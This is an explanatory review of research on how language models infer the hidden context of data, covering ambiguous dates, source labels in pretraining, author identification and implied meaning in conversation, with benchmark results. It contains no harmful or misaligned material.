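# How well AI systems infer the context of their data and interpret context-dependent meaning

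## What context is and how it can be recovered from data

Context is everything outside a piece of data that determines its meaning, including who produced it, where and when, its genre, its audience and its purpose. People who read a note from a colleague or a column in a spreadsheet usually know most of this already and hardly notice that they use it. An AI system often receives only the note or the column, so it has to work out the missing context from the data, ask for it, or guess.

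The meaning of words and numbers can depend on context. The word "bat" can refer to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A reader learns little from "We are closing here now" without knowing the place and time. A temperature of 38 degrees could indicate a fever if the unit is Celsius, or a cold morning if it is Fahrenheit. Jokes and sarcasm are even harder to interpret. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text*, the philosopher Durt (2025) gives the example "This is a very insightful paper", which can be sincere praise or a sarcastic insult.

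Durt uses these cases to distinguish two senses of "context". The narrow sense covers only the surrounding text, the other words in the same input, which Durt calls "co-text". The wide sense also includes the situation, the author and the world the author shares with the reader. Sometimes the surrounding text is enough to settle the meaning, as with a bat that flies out of a cave, which is an animal. It may not be enough in the example of the insightful paper. The next sentence might reveal the sarcasm, but if it doesn't, the reader can recognize it only by knowing about the writer and the occasion.

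Provenance and purpose are two parts of context that matter especially for stored data. Provenance is where the data came from and how it reached the system. Purpose is why someone collected or wrote it and how others may properly use it. A list of names and telephone numbers would look the same whether it held a school's emergency contacts or a sales team's leads. Metadata, which is information about the data such as a source address, a date or a column description, can record both provenance and purpose if someone kept it.

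### What a language model receives

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page the model has fetched all enter this sequence. The model uses it to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Engineers call the sequence "the context", which can be confusing, because a model can have hundreds of thousands of tokens of context and still lack the one fact about an author that it needs to interpret a sentence. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) describes a related paradox, "context frustration", in which contextual input grows while contextual understanding collapses, and users have to help supply the conditions for making sense of the exchange.

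Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input for the final answer. A model can therefore make a guess about context explicit. For example, it might write that a file looks American, check that guess against another row, and only then convert the dates. Without the written step, any such guess has to be made in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token.

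A prior is what a system assumes before it has seen any evidence about the context. Priors usually help, but they mislead when the data is atypical. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on writing whose formality was unusual for the author's age, and found misattributed ages and poorly calibrated confidence. Older authors and formal writing often go together in ordinary text, so it is reasonable to assume that a formal writer is older, but this assumption is wrong for a teenager who writes formally.

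Researchers use probes to find out what a model has inferred but not written down. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. It also cautions that the information a probe decodes may not affect what the model does, so stronger experiments alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

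### The formula, and a column of dates

When the right meaning of a text depends on a context that the reader does not know, the probability of each meaning is an average over the possible contexts:

P(meaning | text) = sum over contexts c of P(meaning | text, c) × P(c | text)

The left side is the probability of a meaning for someone who has only the text. On the right, P(meaning | text, c) is the probability of that meaning if the context were c, which is 1 or 0 when the context determines the meaning. It is weighted by P(c | text), the probability of context c given the text. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to P(text | c) × P(c), the probability of such a text arising in that context times the context's prior probability. Inferring context means getting these weights right, and letting them change the answer is a separate step.

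A date written as 03/04/2026 means 3 April if the day comes first and 4 March if the month does. Suppose a reader knows that the file came from a British supplier and initially assigns a 70% probability to the day coming first. The formula then gives 3 April a probability of 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 70%. If all days of the year are equally likely, seeing this date doesn't change the reader's initial estimate, because the string 03/04/2026 has a probability of 1/365 under either order.

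The same goes for every row whose day is 12 or less, which covers 144 of the 365 dates in a year, about 39%. Twelve of those dates, such as 05/05, mean the same day in either format, but they don't show which format the rest of the column uses. A single row containing 14/03/2026 shows that the format is day-first, because there is no fourteenth month. That date has a probability of 1/365 under day-first and zero under month-first, so the probability of day-first rises to 100% from any starting value above zero.

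If the dates are random, a few rows are usually enough to recover the day-month order. Three rows leave it ambiguous about 6% of the time, and ten rows do so less than once in ten thousand. Real files are seldom random, however, and one that covers only the first days of each month can run to thousands of rows without revealing the order. Twelve rows that run from 01/01/2026 through 01/02/2026 to 01/12/2026 could be either the first of every month or the first twelve days of January. Anyone who knows that the column records rent will choose the first reading, but the digits do not supply that knowledge of the column's purpose. The calculation also assumes that the whole column uses one order. If someone merged the file from two offices, a 14 in one row is no evidence about the row below it, so the reader again needs to know the provenance of the data.

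Software used this logic long before language models did. To interpret an ambiguous date, the system in *Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* first checks whether one of the numbers is too large to be a month, then looks for an unambiguous date elsewhere in the document. If neither settles the order, it assumes the day comes first. This default is a prior set by hand, and users can change it.

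How much context could contribute at most is also something one can calculate. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, do so with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(meaning | utterance) = H(meaning | utterance, context) + I(meaning; context | utterance)

The left side is the uncertainty that remains when a listener has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even if the listener also knew the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. For 03/04/2026 with the 70/30 prior, the left side is 0.88 bits, and knowing the date order removes all of it. Cheng and Cotterell prove that this uncertainty limits how often any system can recover the intended meaning from the utterance alone, regardless of the system's size or how much text it was trained on.

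Cheng and Cotterell tested the result on Mandarin, where speakers may drop a pronoun and leave the listener to supply it. For example, "have chewing gum?", asked of a friend after dinner, means "do *you* have chewing gum?" In about 905,000 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth dropped the pronoun, and the calculated ceiling on accuracy was roughly 93%. A crude rule, which reads off the pronoun when there is one and otherwise guesses "I", reached 85%. Six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did little better. How little web-scale training added to the crude rule is a more useful finding than the models' failure to exceed the ceiling, which the theorem guarantees. These were small models, though, and each was given a single utterance. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, so adding the preceding lines to the input can raise the ceiling.

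### Whether text alone can carry context

All of this assumes that a system trained on text can interpret the evidence in it. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that such training cannot give a system any grasp of meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them for, which concern things outside language. In their best-known thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and takes one islander's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can only return the kind of praise that used to follow similar messages. When a bear attacks her and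 she asks how to defend herself with a few sticks, the octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller give the example of a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asked to execute a program. They agree that the test is unfair, because nothing in the training data connects code with results, and more code of the same kind would not add the connection. They grant that real code includes unit tests, which state the output that a given input should produce, and that a learner equipped to interpret them would have partial access to meaning. They also accept that text combined with photographs or records of interaction could teach a model some meaning.

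The exception may be large, because ordinary writing contains many passages that work rather like unit tests, such as exam questions printed with their answers. One of Bender and Koller's forecasts has also failed. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they thought the problem was beyond any pure language model. Later models do such sums easily. But developers now also train models on human judgements, and often on images, so this success is stronger evidence against the forecast than against the argument.

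*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can learn to infer what sort of author wrote a document without anyone labelling the authors. A collection of web text constantly contradicts itself because its authors disagree, but a single document mostly comes from one author with a more or less coherent set of beliefs and aims. Working out what sort of author began a document therefore helps the model predict how the document continues.

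Andreas built a toy example to show how a model can infer what kind of author wrote a text. In an invented encyclopedia, a third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each unsigned article lists ten propositions from one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, then fitted a linear probe to its activations partway through unseen ones. The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for the first type made it produce that type's propositions 89% of the time, so the information also affected the output. Andreas cites a similar result on real text. In a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, Radford and colleagues found in 2017 a single unit that tracked whether a reviewer was pleased. The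 unit predicted whether ratings were good or bad with 92% accuracy, although the model was trained without ratings, and fixing the unit's value changed the tone of the reviews that the model wrote.

Toy authors are much simpler than real ones, and Andreas claims only that models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of an author's beliefs and goals. The models of 2022 also contradicted earlier text. One continued a story whose narrator "never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by saying that the mother always used to make it for the narrator.

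Evidence that models can infer authors is far stronger now. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews from the 2020 machine-learning conference ICML. This ability depends on the model's existing familiarity with the writer. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but of under 2% of texts by authors it rated as unknown. Written reasoning helped most with writers who were only a little familiar. For Reddit users in this group, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort. In terms of the formula, a text can shift the weights only for a system that has already learned what texts from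 each context look like. Bender and Koller could still reply that matching a style to a name is a pattern in form and need not involve understanding what the author meant.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". If meaning is reference, the link from a word to a thing, then *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the octopus argument, unless something creates the link indirectly. If meaning also includes what philosophers call sense, the way a word presents its object, models may carry some of it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites experiments that map the representations of text models onto those of vision models closely enough to retrieve visual concepts. These results challenge Bender and Koller's argument, but somebody has to build the map, and the map is the kind of connection they said was missing. Researchers still disagree.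 Van Duijn and colleagues report a 2022 survey in which about half of the specialists in language processing thought that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Durt takes a middle position. On understanding, Durt agrees with the sceptics that models have access only to surrounding text, and that a camera would only give them more data of the same sort. But Durt also argues that the patterns in that text are interwoven with the real situations in which people used the language, and that models recombine these patterns in ways that go well beyond parroting. Durt would therefore rather ask how far computation over surrounding text can make up for missing context. Durt answers that it can make up for a good deal, especially when a person interprets the output, but does not measure how much. Experiments can settle this version of the question, and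 the answer will differ from case to case. For example, the octopus could learn from a single 14 which number is the month, without ever having seen a calendar, but it could not learn that the column records rent if no message mentioned it.

### Four questions to ask of any case

A wrong answer about context-dependent data can have quite different causes, and four questions help to tell them apart:

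1. Does the input hold enough evidence to determine the context?
2. Does the system infer the context?
3. Does the system use it in its answer?
4. Does the system notice when the context is missing?

Whether context can be recovered depends on both the data and what the reader already knows or can do. Sometimes one can calculate whether it is recoverable, as with the dates, and sometimes the best available check is whether well-informed people can recover it. Researchers can test whether a model has inferred the context by using probes or asking it directly. To test whether the model uses the context, they change it, keep everything else the same and compare the answers. Andreas describes such a test with questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model answered truthfully 38% of the time after a neutral introduction, 58% when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful Professor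 Smith, and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories.

Noticing is the easiest of the four abilities to overlook, because ordinary scoring may not show whether a model noticed an ambiguity. The grading instructions in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) list every valid reading of an ambiguous date and count any of them as correct. This is fair to a model that has to pick one, but a model that recognised the ambiguity gets the same mark as one that did not. A sample answer in *Kanana* (2025), a report on a family of bilingual language models, shows that a model can display one ability without another. The model converted both 01/02/2022, listed with 12/31/2021, and 02-01-22, listed with 31-12-21, to 2 January, so each conversion followed the order of the unambiguous date in the same format. It then warned that the year of the dashed dates was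 uncertain but did not mention the day and the month.

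## Invented grammars in which the hidden source is known

When a model misidentifies the author of an ordinary text, it is hard to tell why, because nobody knows exactly how much the text reveals about its author. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a language. They decide which source produces each text and what each source can write, so they can check whether a model correctly identifies the source.

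### Learning from a prompt as inference about a source

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used an invented language to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the language model GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from such lists. They attribute this ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography follows one hidden pattern throughout, which they call a concept, and a model predicts the later sentences better if it infers the concept from the earlier ones. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the same skill lets the model continue the list. On this account, learning from a prompt is inference about a hidden source, and the concept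 is the unknown context.

A list of examples is unlike natural text, which makes the concept harder to infer. Biographies usually move from a nationality to an occupation, but the prompt jumps from "German" to another name. Xie and colleagues prove that a model that has learned its training data perfectly will still infer the right concept if each example provides more evidence about the concept than the jumps obscure. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If each example halves this relative weight, ten examples reduce it to about a thousandth of its initial value.

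They tested this on small networks, using about 10 million tokens of invented text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. More examples didn't help a network trained on only one concept, because it had never needed to infer a concept. The networks also failed on prompts from concepts outside their training data. The experiment also showed that how well a network predicts ordinary text can be a misleading measure of how well it answers these prompts. A 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, answered 81% of the prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older type of network, answered 96% correctly even though it was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

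*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account from toy data to large language models. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites an experiment in which small trained transformers approximated the correct Bayesian average over hidden causal structures.

### Thirty-two sources, with and without labels

In all of these experiments, the model is not told the source and has to infer it. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a label in the training data identifies the source.

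The texts come from a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a short string of other symbols. Generation starts from a single symbol and passes through five levels. At each level, rules replace every symbol with two or three symbols of the next level, so a finished text has between 32 and 243 tokens. Each level has two rule sets, and a coin toss picks one of them for the whole text. The five tosses have 2⁵ = 32 possible combined outcomes, and the combined outcome is the text's hidden source. A source may allow very few texts. In a two-level example from the paper, one source can produce only 0001, 00101, 11101 and 111101.

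Higuchi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers to predict the next token of such texts. Five slots came before each text. For one model, the slots were always blank. For the others, they showed the outcome of the first toss, the first three or all five in half of the training texts, and were blank in the other half. At test time the slots were blank for every model, a format that the models trained with toss outcomes had also been trained on.

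In the main test, each model completed a new text from its first few tokens, and a parser checked whether the whole string was grammatical. The table gives the share that passed, by prompt length.

| Labels in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| First level | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| First three levels | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
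| All five levels | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given five tokens, the models that had seen three or five labels almost always failed. Given ten, they had nearly caught up with the model that had seen no labels, and given 25, the models that had seen one or three labels did better than that model.

These scores are only indirect evidence of how well a model infers the source. The parser pools the rules of all 32 sources, so a model could pass by consistently following any source that fits the prompt, even the wrong one. Given a single token, even the model without labels scored 0%, although any grammatical text would have passed. Models may therefore do poorly on short prompts partly because they have difficulty starting a text.

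To test the inference more directly, Higuchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recover the coin tosses from the models' activations. They counted a success only if every toss down to a given level was right, so guessing would succeed half the time for one level and 3% of the time for all five. After five tokens, the probes did no better than guessing on the models trained with three or five labels, but much better on the model trained without labels. By 50 or 100 tokens, the difference largely disappeared. A linear probe can miss information that a model holds in a more complicated form, but here the probes' failures match the models' failed continuations.

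Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with the same kind of weighted average over contexts as in the example of the ambiguous date, with the labels as the contexts. The first factor is now the skill of continuing a text whose source is known, and the second is the skill of working out the source. A labelled text gives practice only in the first skill. A model that knows both rule sets of some level perfectly but cannot tell which one applies may begin a group of symbols under one set and finish it under the other, producing a string that neither allows. A long prompt makes the source easy to recognise, so being worse at working out the source no longer matters, and the model's extra practice at continuing text from a known source can improve its output.

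This explains the direction of the results better than their size. Even the label-trained models saw half of their texts without labels, and it isn't obvious why half the practice should turn 81% into 0%. If labels improve the first factor, we would also expect the model with all five to do best on long prompts, but it did no better than the model without labels. The oddest finding is that all four models predicted the next token of ordinary test texts equally well. Their average loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by no more than 0.0005 at any reported position, including the fifth token. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the gain in one factor offsets the loss in the other, but such an exact balance at every position would be a remarkable coincidence.

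The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that models can learn to infer a source from a few tokens when training requires it, but can fail to learn this when labels provide much of the information about the source. Labeling one level out of five did not cause this failure.

### Web addresses in real training data

Developers still have a reason to use labels, which can make training cheaper. The web contains jokes about Apple's Tim Cook and serious biographies of him, and standard training presents them without their sources. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain of each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the text. They trained the model to predict the text but not the domain. For the last 10% of training, they left the domains out so that the model would also work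 without them.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, while an ordinary model trained on the same amount of data averaged 55.7. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so training with addresses took a third less data. One point is a small margin when each setting was trained only once, but Gao and colleagues also found gains in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three collections of web text. As in the invented grammars, training with addresses did not improve the average prediction of ordinary text.

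The final phase was essential. When every document kept its address until the end of training, the average score without addresses at test time fell to 50.3, five points below ordinary training. When the 10% of documents without addresses were spread throughout training instead of saved for the end, the average was 56.4.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain with its own random string of characters, used consistently. The average was again 56.7. The random strings contain no information about the sites themselves, so the benefit must come from knowing which documents come from the same site. The groups have to be fairly narrow, since keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2. Gao and colleagues guess that the model learns to prioritise useful sources or organises what it learns better, but they leave the question open.

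The meaning of an address does matter when someone supplies one at test time. On a test of common sense, the model trained with addresses scored 61% when the question followed the address of a trivia site, and 54% when it followed that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model did not have to infer the context in this test, because the address supplied it.

### How the two results fit together

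Gao and colleagues put five worked examples before each question in their main tests, which gives a model plenty of text from which to infer the kind of document it is in. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared long and short prompts directly. They tested an ordinary model and one trained with full web addresses in front of 90% of its texts. Both had 1.5 billion parameters, and neither was given addresses during testing. With five worked examples, the model trained on addresses averaged 47.8 and the ordinary model 46.7. Without examples, they averaged 46.9 and 46.7.

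This confirms only half of the result from the invented grammars, though Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi take it as confirmation. The benefit again depended on a long prompt, but short prompts showed no harm. The amount of unlabelled text can't explain the difference, since half of the grammar texts had no labels, compared with only a tenth of the web texts. A likelier reason is that even a bare test question in English reveals far more about what should follow than five arbitrary symbols. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. When the same team copied the two-phase schedule of Gao and colleagues, their model scored 46.7 with five examples, no better than with ordinary training. They suggest that different data, models or test software may be responsible.

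Probe results on real text also look more favourable to training with labels. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used activations after up to 100 tokens to predict a document's topic, its quality and which of 13 *Guardian* writers wrote it. The probes did worst on the model trained without labels in all three tasks. The grammar models had also caught up by 100 tokens, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

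*Beyond URLs* also describes putting the label after the text, where the model has to predict it, so working out the source becomes part of the training. With a detailed description of topic and format as the label, a model matched ordinary training with 20% less data. This looks like a natural remedy for the failure on short prompts, because Higuchi and colleagues had placed their labels only before the text.

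### Source labels in 2026, and the limits of toy grammars

Developers have since used source labels to train large production models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training a 196-billion-parameter model with a line before each text that gave its content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict both this line and the text, and after that only the text. The developers expected the labels to speed up learning, but their description of the method doesn't compare the model with one trained without labels.

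In a smaller controlled comparison, labelling training articles with their source improved answers only modestly. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without the web address, country and continent in front. They then asked questions such as which agency releases census numbers, once for each of two countries, and checked whether the model shifted towards the right answer both times. The prompt named the country, so the model did not have to infer it. With 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels succeeded on 24.1% of the pairs and the model trained without them on 21.4%. With 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%, so size made far more difference than labels. Labels also could not make up for the absence of a whole continent from the training data.

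Inferring the source from the text is not always desirable. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, consider a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, whoever writes the prompt can influence the model's estimate of the source, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make it write like Reddit. A model that receives the source as a separate input does not need to estimate it. But when nobody supplies that input, the system that Castillo and colleagues built predicts it from the preceding text, so it still infers the source.

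The invented grammars leave out much of what makes this inference difficult in practice. They have 32 equally likely sources, and a full label identifies the source completely. Real sources overlap and have no fixed number, and a web address is weak evidence of an author's purpose or intended audience. The threshold of five to ten tokens is specific to these grammars. A model can infer a good deal about a text from the four words "Dear Sir or Madam", but no training would let it infer the place and time from the five words "We are closing here now" alone. The grammar models also had no further training after learning to predict text, and they could not reason in writing before continuing a string. A more relevant test for current systems would train two large models on the same real text, one with source labels and one without, and compare them on notes and messages of a few words.

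## Implied meaning in conversation

In conversation, a listener can understand every word and still miss what the speaker means. Suppose Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies, "I have to work." Juan hasn't said no, but Esther understands that he isn't coming. A meaning that a speaker conveys without saying it is called an implicature. Esther replies ironically, "Perfect timing, as always," meaning the opposite. Then she adds, "I still have forty chairs to carry upstairs," which is literally a statement about the work she has left but also an indirect request for help.

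Each of these meanings depends on what Esther and Juan know about each other and about the occasion. If Juan tended bar where Esther was holding the party, "I have to work" would mean yes.

### How a hearer works out what was meant

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that hearers can infer implied meaning because they assume that speakers cooperate. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) summarises his theory. Under Grice's cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Four maxims make this more specific: speakers should give enough information but not too much (quantity), say what is true (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear and brief (manner).

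Esther can reason from these maxims to Juan's refusal. His reply doesn't answer her question, so on the surface it breaks the maxim of relation. She has no reason to think he has stopped cooperating, so she looks for something that would make the reply relevant. They both know that people can't usually be at work and at a party at once, so he must mean no. Juan can use the same method on her "perfect timing", which is so obviously false that she can't expect him to believe it. Linguists call breaking a maxim this openly "flouting" it. A speaker can also cancel an implicature. Juan could add "but I'll come afterwards" without contradicting himself, though he could not add "but I don't have to work".

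The Rational Speech Act model expresses this kind of reasoning as arithmetic. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker must refer to one of them with a single word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". A literal listener who hears "blue" assigns each blue object a 50% probability of being the one the speaker means.

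The speaker anticipates this. In the simplest version of the model, the speaker picks each word in proportion to how likely it is to lead the literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so the speaker says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so each has probability 1/2. A listener who knows all this applies Bayes' rule:

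P(object | word) is proportional to P(object) × P(word | object)

If the objects were equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square a weight of 1/2 and the blue circle a weight of 1/3, which correspond to probabilities of 60% and 40%. The listener favors the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". If the listener had initially thought the circle one and a half times as likely as the blue square, hearing "blue" would make the two equally likely.

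This listener has to know what else the speaker could have said, which is easy with four words and hard in open conversation. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models supply the alternatives in a guessing game. One player gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold, and the other guesses the number. For example, when the number was 70, people who heard "early winter" guessed 76 on average. Even without the Rational Speech Act calculation, the largest language models guessed about as accurately as people, although their guesses varied less. Adding the calculation improved their guesses only slightly, but it made them better at choosing clues.

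### From GPT-3 to the human average

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tests models on 600 exchanges like the one about the party. For most models, it compares the probability of the exchange followed by "which means no" with that of the same exchange followed by "which means yes". Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. GPT-3 scored 57.7%. GPT-4, a later model trained to follow instructions, scored 81.8%, and 86.5% when the prompt included five examples with written reasoning.

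In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and gets the reply "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is a bus but it is unreliable. With five examples and no reasoning, GPT-4 got this wrong under all six wordings of the prompt, but with reasoning it got it right under five of them.

Early models gained little of this skill from learning to predict text. A 52-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere scored 65% with five examples in its prompt, and a version that Cohere had also trained on varied instructions scored 75%. Scores did not fall when Ruis and colleagues gave the examples random labels in the prompts of two instruction-trained models, so those examples mostly showed the models what format to answer in. GPT-4 did worse on replies that depend heavily on the situation than on stock phrases. For example, "Some", in answer to "You know all these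 people?", nearly always means "not all", whereas recognizing "I've gotta get up early" as a refusal of a nightcap requires knowing that a nightcap means staying up later.

Scores have since risen less than one might expect. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) reused this dataset, with 718 exchanges in English and a Chinese adaptation of each. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 85.8% in English without being shown examples or writing out its reasoning, four points above GPT-4 under similar conditions and about level with the average person in the earlier study.

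Models have little room left to improve on this test. The best human annotator scored 92%, and some of the human errors came from wrong labels or exchanges with more than one sensible reading. Scores on the test's forced choice between yes and no may also depend on something besides understanding the reply. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 75%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion, scored 66%, even though DeepSeek did better on all ten of the other English tasks that Cao and colleagues set.

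### Purpose-written stories and television dialogue

*PILAPS* has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. They cover eight phenomena: implicature, irony, indirect speech, flouted maxims, humour, metaphor, deceit and whether two sentences form a coherent story. Each language has short exchanges, 165 items that researchers wrote for testing, and 60 longer items from a television comedy (*The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese). In one of the stories written for testing, Lenny asks his date where she lives and she says, "I live on the moon." The model has to infer that she doesn't want him to know.

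Cao and colleagues tested eight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three sizes of Qwen3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three Llama models. Three phenomena appear in both the purpose-written and the television items, so results for these can be compared directly. The table shows the English scores of Gemini, a weaker model (Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters), and ten native speakers who answered the television items.

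| | Gemini, written | Gemini, television | Llama, written | Llama, television | People, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 100% | 78% | 63% | 27% | 66% |
| Irony | 97% | 95% | 65% | 48% | 85% |
| Flouted maxims | 98% | 87% | 75% | 47% | 79% |

Every model's average score across the three phenomena was lower on television dialogue, in both languages. Llama scored 27% on humour, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five punchlines. Gemini, however, beat the human average on all three in English. In Chinese, it beat people on humour (85% against 67%) and irony (95% against 90%) but scored one point lower than them on flouted maxims.

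Each television score is based on only 20 items, so one item is worth five points and Gemini's two-point drop on irony is too small to be meaningful. The human baseline is also modest. The participants came from the University of Cambridge and were asked for their first, natural interpretation. For humour, the right answer was the punchline the scriptwriters had used, but a person can understand a joke and still prefer another ending. Gemini may also have seen the scripts in training, because Cao and colleagues changed the names and shortened the scenes but otherwise kept the original dialogue. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that people understand implied meaning better than models do.

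Some models performed very differently in English and Chinese. Llama 3.3 averaged 67% in English and 54% in Chinese across all eleven tasks, while DeepSeek averaged 81% in English and 86% in Chinese. Gemini averaged 93% in both. Differences in training data could plausibly explain this, since implied meaning relies on conventions that vary between languages, but the models also differ in many other ways.

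### Literal readings, and what prompts change

When models chose a wrong answer, it was usually the literal one. In the purpose-written English items, 79% of the errors that Cao and colleagues could classify were literal readings. On television dialogue, people made literal errors too, but these were a larger share of the models' errors in every comparison. The gap was small for flouted maxims in English, where 65% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 60% of people's. It was largest for irony in Chinese, at 76% compared with 15%, although the ten Chinese speakers made only about 20 errors there in total.

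Cao and colleagues also prompted models to write some reasoning before answering, either by thinking step by step or by considering what the speaker thought, felt or intended. Considering the speaker reduced the share of literal errors in the purpose-written English items from 79% to 73%, while step-by-step thinking raised it slightly. However, models replaced some of the literal readings with other wrong ones. The speaker prompt raised Llama 3.3's overall English score by four points and lowered Gemini's by nearly two.

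Sato and colleagues went further and put a summary of Grice's theory in the prompt. They used five phenomena from the English collection that also supplied the purpose-written items in *PILAPS*. Every model they tested improved, one by almost ten points, and GPT-4o scored above the human level from an earlier study. Naming the theory without summarizing it improved the larger models' scores by one to three points. These models evidently had some relevant knowledge that they used only when the prompt mentioned the theory.

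In the *PILAPS* tests, the models' built-in reasoning was off or at its minimum so that it wouldn't interfere with the comparison of prompts. The scores may therefore understate what the same models can do in ordinary use. Step-by-step prompts raised the average on the short English exchanges by almost six points, which supports this possibility. But they lowered the average on English television dialogue by about one point, and Gemini did not gain overall from either kind of prompt. These results therefore don't show that reasoning closes the gap between written items and television. The eight models also did not include the largest ones available in late 2026.

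### Where models still trail people

In a *Nature Human Behaviour* study that Dolan (2024) described for the news site PsyPost, GPT-4 often matched or surpassed people at understanding indirect requests but struggled to detect faux pas. Models still did worse than people in several tests from 2026, mostly when the material came from real exchanges.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, tested models including GPT-5.4 on 271 implicatures. The strongest models matched people on "some", which usually implies "not all", but two of the models also got every one of these items right without seeing the sentence, so they could answer from their priors alone. On invented two-line conversations, the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, scored 81% and people scored 91%. On excerpts from real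 telephone conversations, the best model scored 60% and people scored 78%. In one excerpt, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that they play golf near home.

The researchers then added a remark that cancelled the implicature. Suppose Bo offers to help and Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. If Aya adds that Cai must have done it by now, she cancels that implication. The best model both recognised the implicature and lowered its probability after the cancellation in 40% of the telephone items, compared with 72% for people. However, people rated likelihood on a seven-point scale, while models chose between true and false. For GPT-5.4, the researchers estimated a probability from ten answers. If all ten were "true" before a remark that strengthened the implicature, the estimate could not rise and the model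 failed the item automatically. This may partly explain GPT-5.4's score of 32% on strengthening remarks.

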